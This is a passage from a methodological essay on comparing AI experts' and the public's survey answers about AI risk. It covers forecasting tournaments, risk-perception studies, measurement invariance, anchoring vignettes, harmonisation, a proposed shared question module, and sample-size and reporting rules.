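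FRI's 2026 results on artificial general intelligence (AGI) show a milder version of the confusion. FRI's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, but that date applies only if more than half of LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists. The median expert put the probability of such agreement at 80%. Allowing for the other 20%, the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI is closer to 2057 or 2058.

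### When AI might have experiences

In a 2025 survey, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and the US public when there will be AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that feel or perceive something from their own point of view. In separate questions, each group also predicted the other's answers. A gap between one group's answers and the other group's predictions of them shows a misunderstanding between the groups, which is different from a disagreement about AI.

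The survey, of 582 researchers and 838 members of the public, asked about timing in the same two formats as ESPAI. The median answers to the fixed-years version were:

| AI with subjective experience exists | Researchers | Public | Public minus researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% | +4 |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% | +5 |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Never | 10% | 25% | +15 |

The public gave such systems a higher probability than researchers did for 2034, but a lower one for 2100. Which group seems to expect them sooner therefore depends on which date is reported.

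The fixed-probabilities version can make the same beliefs look different. Someone who sees a 25% chance that such systems will never exist can't name a year by which the chance of their existing reaches 90%, while someone who puts "never" at 10% barely can. At high probabilities, this format would tend to make the public appear to expect such systems much later than researchers do, even though the public gave the higher probability for 2034.

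These questions have dates but no usable rule for settling them, because scientists have no agreed test for subjective experience. Two people who both answer 30% for 2034 may be imagining different evidence, and in 2034 they may still disagree about what the answer is.

### What settled questions can test

FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a check on forecasters' accuracy. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the median among the experts on AI was 3%.

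By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Overall accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

Even if one group had clearly been more accurate, that wouldn't have settled the matter, because skill at predicting events a few years away, with plenty of past data, may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The outcome of the extinction question will provide almost no evidence either, since both groups expect humanity to survive to 2100. Someone who gave extinction a 0.38% chance gave survival 99.62%, and someone who gave extinction 3% gave survival 97%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only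 1.03 to 1.

Telling such estimates apart would take many comparable events, and there aren't enough extinction risks to provide them. If there were 100 independent risks, each with a 0.38% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happened would be about 68%. If each had a 3% chance, it would be only 5%.

AI forecasters raise the same difficulty. FRI reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Two months later, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' 2%. Their forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

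Questions that have been resolved are better for exposing errors in the beliefs behind a forecast. In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks. LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in late 2025, when their median forecast for scores on a test of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, though on this small test that meant solving only five problems.

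Experts who underestimate AI progress may not be underestimating the risk of catastrophe. But by their own figures, an expert who became convinced that progress would be rapid should raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to about 10%. Researchers can check predictions about the speed of progress against questions that have already resolved, but the assumed link between speed and catastrophe remains untested.

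The tournament's accuracy results cover only experts and superforecasters, so they can't show whether the public forecasts AI better or worse than they do. LEAP can provide that comparison as its questions resolve. An early result came on May 8, 2026, while LEAP's spring survey was still open. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks lasting 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes shorter than the experts' median.

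## Whether the same words mean the same thing to both groups

LEAP's settlement rules define what counts as an AI disaster, but attitude questions rarely define their terms, so experts and the public can interpret the same question differently. Asked whether AI is a serious risk, a researcher may take "AI" to mean a class of methods that includes spam filters and software for reading X-rays, while an accountant may think of ChatGPT. "Risk" could mean the chance that something goes wrong, the damage if it does, or the unfairness of endangering people who never agreed to it.

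People seem to differ in what they recognise as AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which few Americans could identify AI in everyday situations. Someone who doesn't know that a useful service relies on AI can't count it among AI's benefits.

Differences in what the words mean to each group probably explain only part of Pew's gap on AI's impact. When Pew asked about medical care specifically, the share of experts expecting a positive impact was 40 points higher than the public's, about the same as the 39-point gap for the country as a whole. Both groups were thinking about medicine, though they may have pictured different medical tools.

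### What "risky" meant to experts in 1979

The classic evidence on the word "risk" comes from *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979). Risk experts, students, and members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky.

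The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts thought it much less risky, but they rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as more risky than the other groups did.

For 25 of the items, the researchers could compare the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the other groups. The experts seem to have used "risk" to mean annual deaths.

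Part of the disagreement about nuclear power was factual. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, while an official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths. But lay risk ratings also rose with how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Together with people's own estimates of deaths, these two characteristics predicted the average ratings of League members and students almost perfectly.

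The experts and the other three groups gave the hazards similar average ratings on nine characteristics, with nuclear power at or near the extreme for dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control. But none of the nine was related to the experts' judgements of risk. The experts evidently recognised that nuclear power was dreaded and unfamiliar but didn't count this as part of its "risk", so they meant something different by the word than the other groups did.

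*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* explains that risk analysts usually measure risk by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability. It quotes a calculation for a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a 1-in-100-million chance of happening per reactor per year. The expected toll is 0.0005 deaths per reactor per year, about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. An analyst could call this risk small while someone living near the plant calls it large, even if they agree on all the numbers.

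For AI, the same convention could have the opposite effect on experts' answers. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. A researcher who multiplies the probability by the number of deaths would call that an enormous risk, while one who considers only the probability would call it small. We therefore can't predict from the nuclear results which way the word "risk" will bias a survey about AI.

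### Doubts about the early research

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts' judgments of risk differ from the public's or are more accurate.

The 1979 findings rested on just 15 experts from mixed backgrounds and on convenience samples of lay people, as Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) point out in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, adds that the experts were professional risk assessors rather than specialists in the hazards they rated. Their close attention to annual deaths may reflect the habits of risk assessors, and a surgeon or a nuclear engineer might have answered differently.

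Rowe and Wright's other main objection was that no study had matched the groups on characteristics such as age, sex and education, which also affect how people judge risk. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, cite a study of the millennium bug, the feared computer failure at the start of 2000. In it, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the lay group, and the experts were ten years younger on average.

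Thomson and colleagues then compared groups that were much more alike. They asked 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men from the same military academy, to rate the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees rated five kinds clearly higher than the pilots did. On average, trainees rated lightning strikes 69 and pilots rated them 49. The pilots' ratings corresponded more closely to how often the incidents actually occurred.

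So expertise can make a difference even when sex, education and background are the same. The pilots were still about eleven years older, though, and trainee pilots know far more about helicopters than the public does. Also, if most computer experts are young, highly educated men, an expert sample matched to the public's demographics would no longer be representative of computer experts.

### Experts on their own field

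Sjöberg's work with specialists suggests that experts resemble the public more than the 1979 study implied. Specialists' ratings were structured much like the public's and differed in level mainly for risks in their own field. Nuclear experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than the public did, but they rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food experts showed the same pattern. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg concludes that experts give drastically lower ratings than the public only to risks they are responsible for managing.

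If this holds for AI, researchers should rate its dangers lower than the public does, as they did on Pew's item about major harm. But safety specialists, who work most directly on managing catastrophic AI risk, give the highest estimates of all. Many of them chose the job because they were worried about AI, and the same may not be true of nuclear engineers and their field.

Asking AI researchers and the public about unrelated dangers, such as pandemics and food additives, would help explain the gap. If researchers were less worried than the public about those dangers too, the reason would probably be their age, sex or education, or the way they use rating scales. If they were less worried only about AI, their knowledge of it or their stake in it would be a better explanation.

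Sjöberg also shows that ratings depend heavily on what respondents take "risk" to mean. People who define it mainly by the severity of the consequences tend to rate risks higher than people who define it mainly by probability. When a question doesn't specify who is at risk, people seem to rate the risk to others, which they usually consider larger than the risk to themselves. In a 1999 survey of the Swedish population, people thought the risks of information technology fell mainly on others. An item about "the risks of AI" could therefore produce a gap between experts and the public if one group thought of society and the other thought of their own lives.

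Sjöberg warns that the characteristics used in the early research explained 60% or more of the variation in average ratings but only about 20% of the variation between individuals, because averaging removes most personal differences. Dread can therefore predict how a group ranks 30 hazards but explain little about why one person fears AI more than another does. In the German study by Brauner and colleagues, which is based on the same approach, the apparent difference in how experts weigh risk also depended on whether the analysis used individuals or scenario averages.

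### Do the old criticisms apply to AI surveys?

Small samples are no longer a general problem, since Pew, ESPAI and the UCL team each surveyed more than a thousand experts. They remain a problem for the German study's results for single scenarios.

The definition of an expert has only partly improved. Choosing experts from a list of conference authors is a clear rule that another team could repeat, unlike hand-picking a group of 15. But publishing a paper on machine learning shows that someone knows how to build AI, while the surveys are about AI's effects on elections, jobs and human survival. Rowe and Wright warned that people may be called experts because of the role they hold, whether or not their judgements are accurate.

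The criticism about demographics applies fully, because none of the main comparisons matched its expert and public samples. But rough adjustments for sex, ethnicity and age would remove less than a third of the gap Pew found between experts and the public on AI's overall impact.

It is unclear whether education explains much of the rest. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, which would make highly educated experts less optimistic. They also cite a 2020 comparison by Crockett and colleagues that found clear differences between computer science students and the general public, and suggested that education raises trust in AI and lowers perceived risk. The subject people studied may matter more than the length of their education.

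Attitude surveys can't test accuracy, and only forecasting projects such as LEAP try to. Thomson and colleagues describe a framework by Bolger and Wright in which experts are likely to judge well if the task resembles their daily work and they get usable feedback on earlier judgements. Pilots meet both conditions, and get their feedback by discussing investigators' reports on every accident. AI researchers get regular feedback on what new models can do, but none on human extinction, and estimating its probability isn't part of most researchers' work. The framework therefore gives no reason to expect their estimates of extinction to be better than anyone else's.

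Expertise improves risk judgements only modestly, even in some favourable cases. Wright and colleagues found that insurance underwriters judged life-threatening risks somewhat more accurately than students did, but according to Thomson and colleagues, both groups made similar kinds of overestimates.

### A model of how people answer

*Measurement invariance* means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test for it with a simple model of each answer:

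answer = intercept + loading × underlying view + error

Suppose the underlying view is a person's concern about AI, which can't be observed directly but runs from 0 to 10. The *loading* is how much the survey answer rises when concern rises by one point. The *intercept* is the expected answer from someone with no concern, and the *error* is everything else that affects the answer, such as selecting the wrong option by accident.

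Two groups can differ in three ways that matter for a comparison:

- **Structure.** The same items should belong together in both groups. If people who worry about jobs also tend to worry about rogue AI among the public, but not among experts, a combined "concern score" measures one attitude in the public and a mixture of two in experts.
- **Loadings.** An item should respond equally strongly to concern in both groups. Agreeing that "AI will transform society" might express fear among the public and mere confidence in the technology among experts.
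- **Intercepts.** People with equal concern should start from the same point. When they don't, as *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* explains, members of one group systematically give higher or lower ratings, which creates a difference between the averages.

The table gives an invented example with three items on a scale from 1 to 7. Experts and the public have the same level of concern, 4 out of 10, and every loading is 0.5, so concern adds 2 points to each answer. Only the intercept for the third statement differs between the groups. Experts have seen many AI systems fail, so they agree with that statement more readily at any level of concern.

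| Item | Experts' intercept | Public's intercept | Experts' answer | Public's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about where AI is heading | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI's dangers outweigh its benefits | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| AI systems can fail in harmful ways | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

In a poll that used only the third item, experts would appear one point more concerned than the public. Averaging all three items would still leave a gap of a third of a point, even though the two groups are equally concerned.

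Unequal intercepts can also hide a real difference. If the public's concern were 6 instead of 4, its answer to the third item would be 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, the same as the experts' answer. The poll would then show no difference between the groups, even though their levels of concern are two points apart.

Researchers fit the model to both groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ and then forcing them to be equal, one set at a time. If forcing a set to be equal makes the model fit much worse, that set differs between the groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that researchers need equal loadings to compare relationships, and equal intercepts as well to compare averages. In AI surveys, one such relationship is how strongly perceived risk lowers people's overall opinion of AI.

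### Why a single item can't be tested

For one item with equal loadings, the model reduces to a short equation:

gap in answers = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in views

A poll measures only the left-hand side of the equation. The one-point gap on the third item could mean that the groups have identical views but intercepts one point apart, or identical intercepts but views two points apart. A larger sample wouldn't show which explanation is right, just as it wouldn't fill in the missing cells in the comparison of two surveys. If a survey has several items, one that is out of line with the others can reveal the problem.

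The best-known figures on AI risk, including ESPAI's 5%, Quinnipiac's 73% and Pew's 56% and 17%, each come from a single survey question, so they can't be tested in this way.

Pew's seven concerns could be tested for whether they measure the same thing in both groups, because both groups rated them on the same scale. The published results already suggest that the seven don't measure one general level of concern in the same way in both groups. Job loss highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 20 points for less human connection, but there was no gap for bias. If one shared attitude lay behind all the answers, with similar loadings and equal intercepts, the gaps should have been roughly alike.

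Intercepts can differ even when experts and the public understand the questions the same way. Experts are less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so they have a reason to worry less about job loss in particular. If the test for equal intercepts fails, adding up the items would be misleading, and researchers have to find out why the intercepts differ.

A survey can pass a measurement invariance test even if the two groups understand its questions differently, because these tests are good at finding one odd item but can miss a misunderstanding that affects the whole questionnaire. If the public reads "AI" as "chatbots" in every item, all its answers may shift together, and the shift will appear in the model as a difference in concern.

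### Tests of AI attitude scales

No published study appears to have tested an AI attitude or risk scale for invariance between AI experts and the public, though researchers have tested several such scales for invariance between other groups.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) reports a test of whether a scale of perceived threats works the same way across three areas in which people might encounter AI. Equal loadings, meaning that each item is as strongly related to perceived threat in one area as in another, narrowly passed. If the loadings were equal, chance would produce a loss of fit that large about 5% of the time. Equal intercepts, meaning that people who perceive the same level of threat give the same average answer to an item in each area, failed, with a probability under 1%. The failure came mainly from one item, and the remaining intercepts passed once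 the researchers let that item's intercept vary. Even the area of use can therefore change how people answer a question about AI's threats.

Many tests compare men with women. *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* reports that a short scale worked almost equally well for male and female nurses in Peru. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* (Çelik Demirci, Besalti and Kul, 2026) also reports invariance by gender among 941 trainee teachers, but that scale measures confidence in using AI rather than attitudes to its risks.

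*Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a comparison of experts and the public. The researchers gave a 12-item scale to 920 undergraduates at a Chinese university. Measurement invariance, meaning that the scale works the same way in each group, held fully between men and women, but only partly between students of science and technology and students of the humanities and social sciences. Li and colleagues had suggested beforehand that science and technology students might think of AI as a technical system, while the others might think more about ethics and society.

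If students on the same campus don't all use the scale the same way, it would be unwise to assume that AI researchers and the general public do. However, the study does not show how large the resulting error would be, and most science students are not AI experts.

### Asking people what they understood

A more direct check is the *cognitive interview*, in which a person answers a survey item and then explains the answer to an interviewer. For an item about concern over biased AI decisions, the interviewer might ask "What did 'biased' mean to you here?" or "Can you give an example of what you were thinking of?"

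The item on bias would be a good place to start, because Pew found the two groups equally concerned about it. A researcher may have been thinking of a hiring system that rejects qualified women, while a member of the public may have been thinking of a chatbot with political opinions. If so, the two groups gave similar answers about different concerns.

Most existing interviews about AI show what people think about it, but weren't designed to find out how people read a particular survey item. For example, McClain and colleagues interviewed 30 of Pew's experts to let them expand on their views. Brauner and colleagues cite another example, interviews by Jensen and colleagues (2024) with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts, in which both groups said that AI systems reflect the values and biases of their creators.

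Twenty interviews per group might uncover the main misreadings but couldn't show how common each one is. To measure that, a survey could follow the item with a closed question, such as whether respondents were thinking mainly of chatbots, AI in general or possible future systems. Researchers could then compare experts and members of the public who had the same kind of AI in mind.

### Anchoring vignettes

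Interviews can show what people think a question is about but are less useful for finding out how much concern a person must feel before choosing "very concerned". Gary King and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate a few invented people, described in short *anchoring vignettes*. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two respondents rate them differently, they are using the scale differently.

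In the team's best-known example, respondents in China reported having more say in their government than respondents in Mexico did. But the Chinese respondents also gave much higher ratings to the invented people in the vignettes. When the researchers compared each self-rating with the same person's ratings of the vignettes, Mexico ranked higher than China.

The method could show what people mean by a "moderate" risk in Politico's poll. Respondents would first rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and then read two vignettes:

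- Lena thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that AI will destroy humanity.
- Omar thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that AI will destroy humanity.

For each, the survey would ask how large a risk that person sees, with the same answer options. Two respondents might answer as follows:

| | Own view | Lena's view | Omar's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Small risk | No risk | Moderate risk |
| Member of the public | Moderate risk | Small risk | Significant risk |

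Politico's total for "at least a moderate risk" would include only the second respondent. But both place their own view between Lena's and Omar's, so the difference in their answers may come entirely from how they use the labels. They could still disagree widely, because that range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Adding vignettes at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would narrow the range.

Vignettes rest on the assumptions that people apply the same standard to the invented person as to themselves, and that both groups understand the descriptions in the same way. The second assumption could fail here if some people have little sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or if experts and the public picture different systems when they read that "AI" will destroy humanity. It would make sense to test the vignettes in interviews with both groups before using them in a survey.

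## How to make expert and public surveys comparable

Researchers who compare countries have worked for decades on problems much like those of comparing AI experts with the public. They call making surveys comparable *harmonisation*, and they can do it in advance, by asking everyone the same questions in the same way, or afterwards, by recoding answers to different questions into common categories.

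### Planning ahead and recoding afterwards

European scholars founded the European Social Survey (ESS) because they didn't consider existing data truly comparable across countries, as its director explains in *20 Years of the European Social Survey* (Fitzgerald and Aizpurua, 2024). Since 2002, participating countries have asked the same or equivalent questions. In its early years the ESS allowed only face-to-face interviews, because people may answer differently online or by telephone.

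The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) also plans ahead. Its members field a 15-minute questionnaire of about 60 questions every year. ISSP's *Working Principles* (2022) require them to ask the questions in one block and in the same order, to use a probability sample of at least 1,000 adults, and to file a technical report. If a country's sample falls too far short of the required size, the ISSP can leave its data out of the combined dataset.

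The rules are looser for facts such as education and occupation. *Variable Harmonization in the Social Sciences* (Winters and Bruker, 2019) reports that the ISSP used to recode these answers afterwards but has planned for comparability since 2001. Members may still write their own background questions, as long as they can deliver the data in the agreed form. An expert survey and a public poll on AI could likewise each keep their own question about education but report the answers in the same categories.

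Granda and Blasczyk (2016), in *Data Harmonization*, describe the European Community Household Panel, which began with uniform questionnaires before a few countries switched to their own national surveys. Converting the national data into the common format took a lot of work by people who knew both questionnaires in detail. They often solved problems with ad hoc decisions to recode or merge categories.

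Recoding can make much of the data comparable when surveys record similar facts. Granda and Blasczyk cite a test across 53 health studies, in which researchers could fully or partly harmonise 64% of the essential measures. Attitudes are probably harder to harmonise because, unlike pounds and kilograms, "very concerned" and "5%" have no fixed conversion.

*Ex-post harmonization of cross-national survey data* (Wysmułek, Tomescu-Dubrow and Kwak, 2021) found "surprisingly little agreement", even among specialists, on standards and strategies for recoding surveys. The paper comes from a project that combines 3,485 national surveys.

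### What to do first

Fitzgerald advises projects with little money to find the biggest risk to comparability and spend what they have on reducing it. For surveys in many languages, that risk may be translation. For surveys of AI experts and the public, it is usually that the two questionnaires cover different things.

The table lists practices from the cheapest to the most expensive. Most are routine in survey research, but few AI surveys use them to make expert and public results comparable.

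| Practice | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full questionnaire, dates and response rates | A few hours of work | Established |
| Reuse another survey's item word for word | Space for one question | Established, and the UCL team did it for AI |
| Interview people about how they understand the items | A few dozen interviews | Established, but rare for AI experts and the public together |
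| Put a shared core module in both surveys | One or two minutes per respondent | Established between countries; the AI module below is a proposal |
| Give random parts of each group the other survey's item | Hundreds or thousands of respondents per version | Split-ballot experiments are established; this use is a proposal |
| Survey both groups together at regular intervals | A new survey each time | Established between countries; LEAP does it for AI forecasts |

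The interviews cost little and can change a questionnaire a great deal. Before Gallup added AI questions to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, it interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that a draft question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants resisted choosing between the two, and one said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about several feelings.

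### A core module for both groups

A short block of questions that any survey could include would give experts and the public at least a few matched items. The draft below has one item each on priority, probability and concern, all about the same outcome. Nobody has tested it, and researchers would need to interview both groups before using it.

> **Introduction.** These questions are about artificial intelligence, or AI. AI includes tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can write text, make images and answer questions. Please also think about more powerful AI that people may build in the future.
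>
> **Priority.** Which ONE of these do you think it is most important to prevent between now and the end of 2050?
>
> - AI causing more than one in ten people in the world to die within five years
> - AI putting large numbers of people out of work
> - AI helping people to spread false information
> - AI helping governments or companies to spy on people
> - AI treating some groups of people unfairly
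> - People losing skills or relationships because they rely on AI
> - Something else (please say what)
> - None of these
> - Don't know
>
> **Description.** The next two questions are about AI causing more than one in ten people in the world to die within five years. Today, that would be more than 800 million people. Count this whether AI acts against people's wishes or people use AI to kill. Count it only if the deaths would not have happened without AI. Take into account any laws and safety measures you expect.
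>
> **Probability.** What do you think is the chance that this will happen by the end of 2050? Please give any number from 0% to 100%. You can use decimals. (Or: Don't know)
>
> **Concern.** How concerned are you that this will happen by the end of 2050? (Extremely, very, somewhat, slightly, not at all, or don't know)

*The kind of AI.* In Gallup's interviews, an abstract definition of AI as doing things that usually require human thinking confused participants more than it helped them. Gallup therefore named common uses and particular tools, and the draft's introduction follows that approach. Gallup's participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, but a question about 2050 has to cover more than chatbots, so the draft adds a sentence about future systems.

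The severity threshold of a tenth of the world's population comes from LEAP, whose experts gave a median probability of 2% for such a catastrophe by 2050. Reusing it gives new surveys a figure for comparison and avoids ESPAI's ambiguous combination of extinction and disempowerment. However, the module doesn't measure the probability of extinction, the outcome in the best-known surveys. A survey that needs that figure could also ask about extinction.

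*The time span and conditions.* A fixed date stops one person from answering about the next decade and another about the next thousand years. The description also includes an instruction to allow for the laws and safety measures respondents expect. Without this instruction, some respondents might imagine AI with no safeguards, as respondents to the Future of Life Institute's item were told to do. The requirement that the deaths would not have happened without AI excludes disasters in which AI played only a minor part.

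Respondents answer the probability question by typing a number, because lists of ranges and examples of rare events can both influence answers. To catch mistakes with small numbers, the screen could repeat each answer in another form ("You said 0.1%, which is 1 chance in 1,000") and let people correct it. Anyone who enters 50% could get a follow-up question on whether they meant an even chance or didn't know.

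The concern item measures concern that the event "will happen", whereas Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival. People can report concern about a remote possibility under either wording, but they are less likely to do so under "will happen".

The priority item asks which risk is "most important to prevent", which is less open to interpretation than which one "worries you most". Its six named options come from different parts of the MIT classification, and the survey should show them in random order. This item comes first because the paragraph about 800 million deaths would draw attention to one of the options if respondents read it first. Putting probability before concern is more arbitrary, but every survey should use the same order.

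The module cannot show whether experts and the public use its items in the same way, because tests of measurement invariance need several items on one attitude. A survey with room for more questions could add a longer scale. LMU Munich's *Measuring attitudes towards AI* describes a six-item scale developed for large survey panels.

### A bridging design

A shared module helps future surveys but doesn't explain the gaps between existing ones. To explain those gaps, researchers and the public each have to answer the question usually put to the other group. For example, the next ESPAI and the next Quinnipiac poll on AI could run in the same month. Each would put ESPAI's extinction question to a random half of its respondents and Quinnipiac's question about human survival to the other half.

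| | ESPAI's item: share who give at least 10% | Quinnipiac's item: share very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Half of ESPAI's sample | The other half |
| Public | Half of Quinnipiac's sample | The other half |

Each column shows how far the groups differ on the same item, and each row shows how much changing the item affects one group's answers. All four cells are needed to separate differences in belief from differences caused by the survey instrument.

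The first column uses a share instead of ESPAI's usual median so that both columns are in the same unit. The researchers should choose the 10% threshold before they see the data.

Experts and the public should answer in similar conditions. If Quinnipiac's interviewers read the questions aloud while the AI researchers in ESPAI answer on a screen, part of the gap between the two groups' answers may come from the way the questions are asked. Asking a small sample of the public the same questions online would help measure that effect.

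Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked AI researchers and US adults about the timing of AI with subjective experience, using both of ESPAI's timing formats. The study therefore already covers all four combinations of group and format, but it compares two formats of a single question rather than two surveys' usual items.

| Median answer | Researchers | Public |
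|---|---|---|
| Chance that such systems exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Researchers look more confident than the public that these systems will arrive this century in the first format, but less confident in the second. The second result is odd because the public also thought it more likely that such systems will never exist. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have produced dates that were too early. When they fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference in median forecasts between the groups or between the formats. A study that used only one format could have reported that the groups disagreed, and the format would have determined which group looked more confident.

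### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *p* is the share who give a certain answer and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. When opinion is evenly divided, *p* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 3.92/d². Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 people per version, and a 10-point difference takes about 390.

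A survey with two versions therefore needs about 3,140 experts to detect a 5-point effect of wording. The table shows the smallest wording effect that past expert surveys could have detected reliably by splitting their respondents in half.

| Expert survey | Respondents | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 | 4 points |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 5 points |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 | 9 points |
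| LEAP, first three surveys | 339 | 15 points |
| German study, 2023 | 119 | 26 points |
| AI safety summit, 2026 | 59 | 36 points |

Pew could not easily have recruited the 3,140 experts needed to detect a 5-point effect. At its response rate, that would have required nearly 25,000 email addresses, about three times as many as it found.

Testing whether a change of item affects experts and the public differently takes even more people, because random error from all four cells enters the calculation. Each cell needs about 780 people to detect a 10-point difference between the two effects, and about 3,140 to detect a 5-point difference. Most expert surveys can realistically detect only the 10-point difference.

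Public samples need to be bigger than the formula suggests, because weighting makes their estimates less precise. Pew's survey of 5,410 members of the public had a margin of error of 1.6 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 3,750 people. A similar poll would need roughly 2,300 people per version instead of 1,570.

Surveying more members of the public can only partly make up for a shortage of experts. With 500 experts and 500 members of the public answering the same item, the smallest detectable gap is about 9 points. With 5,000 members of the public, it falls to between 6 and 7 points, and adding more would hardly help.

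Some expert populations are too small for a precise split-ballot experiment. If a field has 1,000 specialists and all of them respond, each version gets only 500 answers. Asking everyone both versions instead removes much of the random variation, because it compares two answers from the same person. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.5, the smallest detectable effect falls from about 9 points to between 4 and 5.

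Specialists who are asked for both a probability and a level of concern may adjust their second answer to fit their first. Someone who has just put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% may hesitate to say "very concerned". Researchers should therefore reverse the order of the questions for half the specialists. The first answers from both groups then form an ordinary split-ballot experiment, and researchers can check whether the second answers give a different result.

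### What to report

Rules for reporting surveys already exist. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) expects all survey researchers, not just its members, to follow its ethics code (*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, 2026). AAPOR's disclosure list (2023) covers the sponsor, the exact wording and presentation of the questions, and the context that came before them. For surveys in medical journals, *Surveys in clinical research* recommends the CROSS checklist and advises researchers to provide the questionnaire.

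Missing details are hard to recover later. Granda and Blasczyk cite an analysis of 1,721 national surveys, of which only about 60% supplied weights. A quarter of those lacked information on how the weights were constructed.

Comparisons of experts with the public need some further details:

- **Who counts as an expert.** The report should state the rule for inclusion, the size of the list, and how many people researchers invited and how many finished. A reader can then see whether "experts" means conference authors, safety specialists or people who use AI at work.
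- **Response rates.** Both surveys should calculate them in the same way. The ISSP asks its members to count refusals, failed contacts and ineligible people separately, following AAPOR's definitions.
- **Fieldwork dates.** These belong beside the results, because a report often appears a year or more after people answered.
- **Undecided people.** Results with and without "don't know" show how much of a gap comes from experts' greater readiness to give an opinion.
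- **Demographic adjustment.** Researchers can compare the experts who responded with the invitation list. They should also publish the gap before and after adjusting for sex, age and education.

The last of these is a proposal for AI surveys, but the ISSP does something similar. It asks each country for the sex, age, education and employment of its population, so that analysts can judge how representative the sample is.

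Charts need a stricter rule than text, because two bars on one axis look like answers to the same question. A reasonable rule would allow two figures in the same chart only if both surveys asked the same question, with the same answer options, within three months of each other, and if both figures use the same statistic and the same treatment of undecided people. The three-month limit is a judgement; if opinion moved as fast as the public's answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement did in 2023, it would shift about five points in that time. Figures that fail the rule can still appear in separate panels, each with its question printed above it.

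### Grading existing comparisons

Most published comparisons use surveys that are already finished, so readers need a way to judge them. Health researchers sort measures into three grades, described in *The Need for Standardized Data Collection to Improve Harmonization*. Harmonisation is "complete" if a study's questionnaire can yield the desired measure exactly, "partial" if it can yield the measure with some loss of information, and "impossible" if it lacks the necessary information.

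A similar scheme for AI surveys could use these grades:

- **Matched:** the wording and answer options are the same, both samples come from the same country, and the dates are within three months of each other. Small differences in the introduction are acceptable if the report mentions them.
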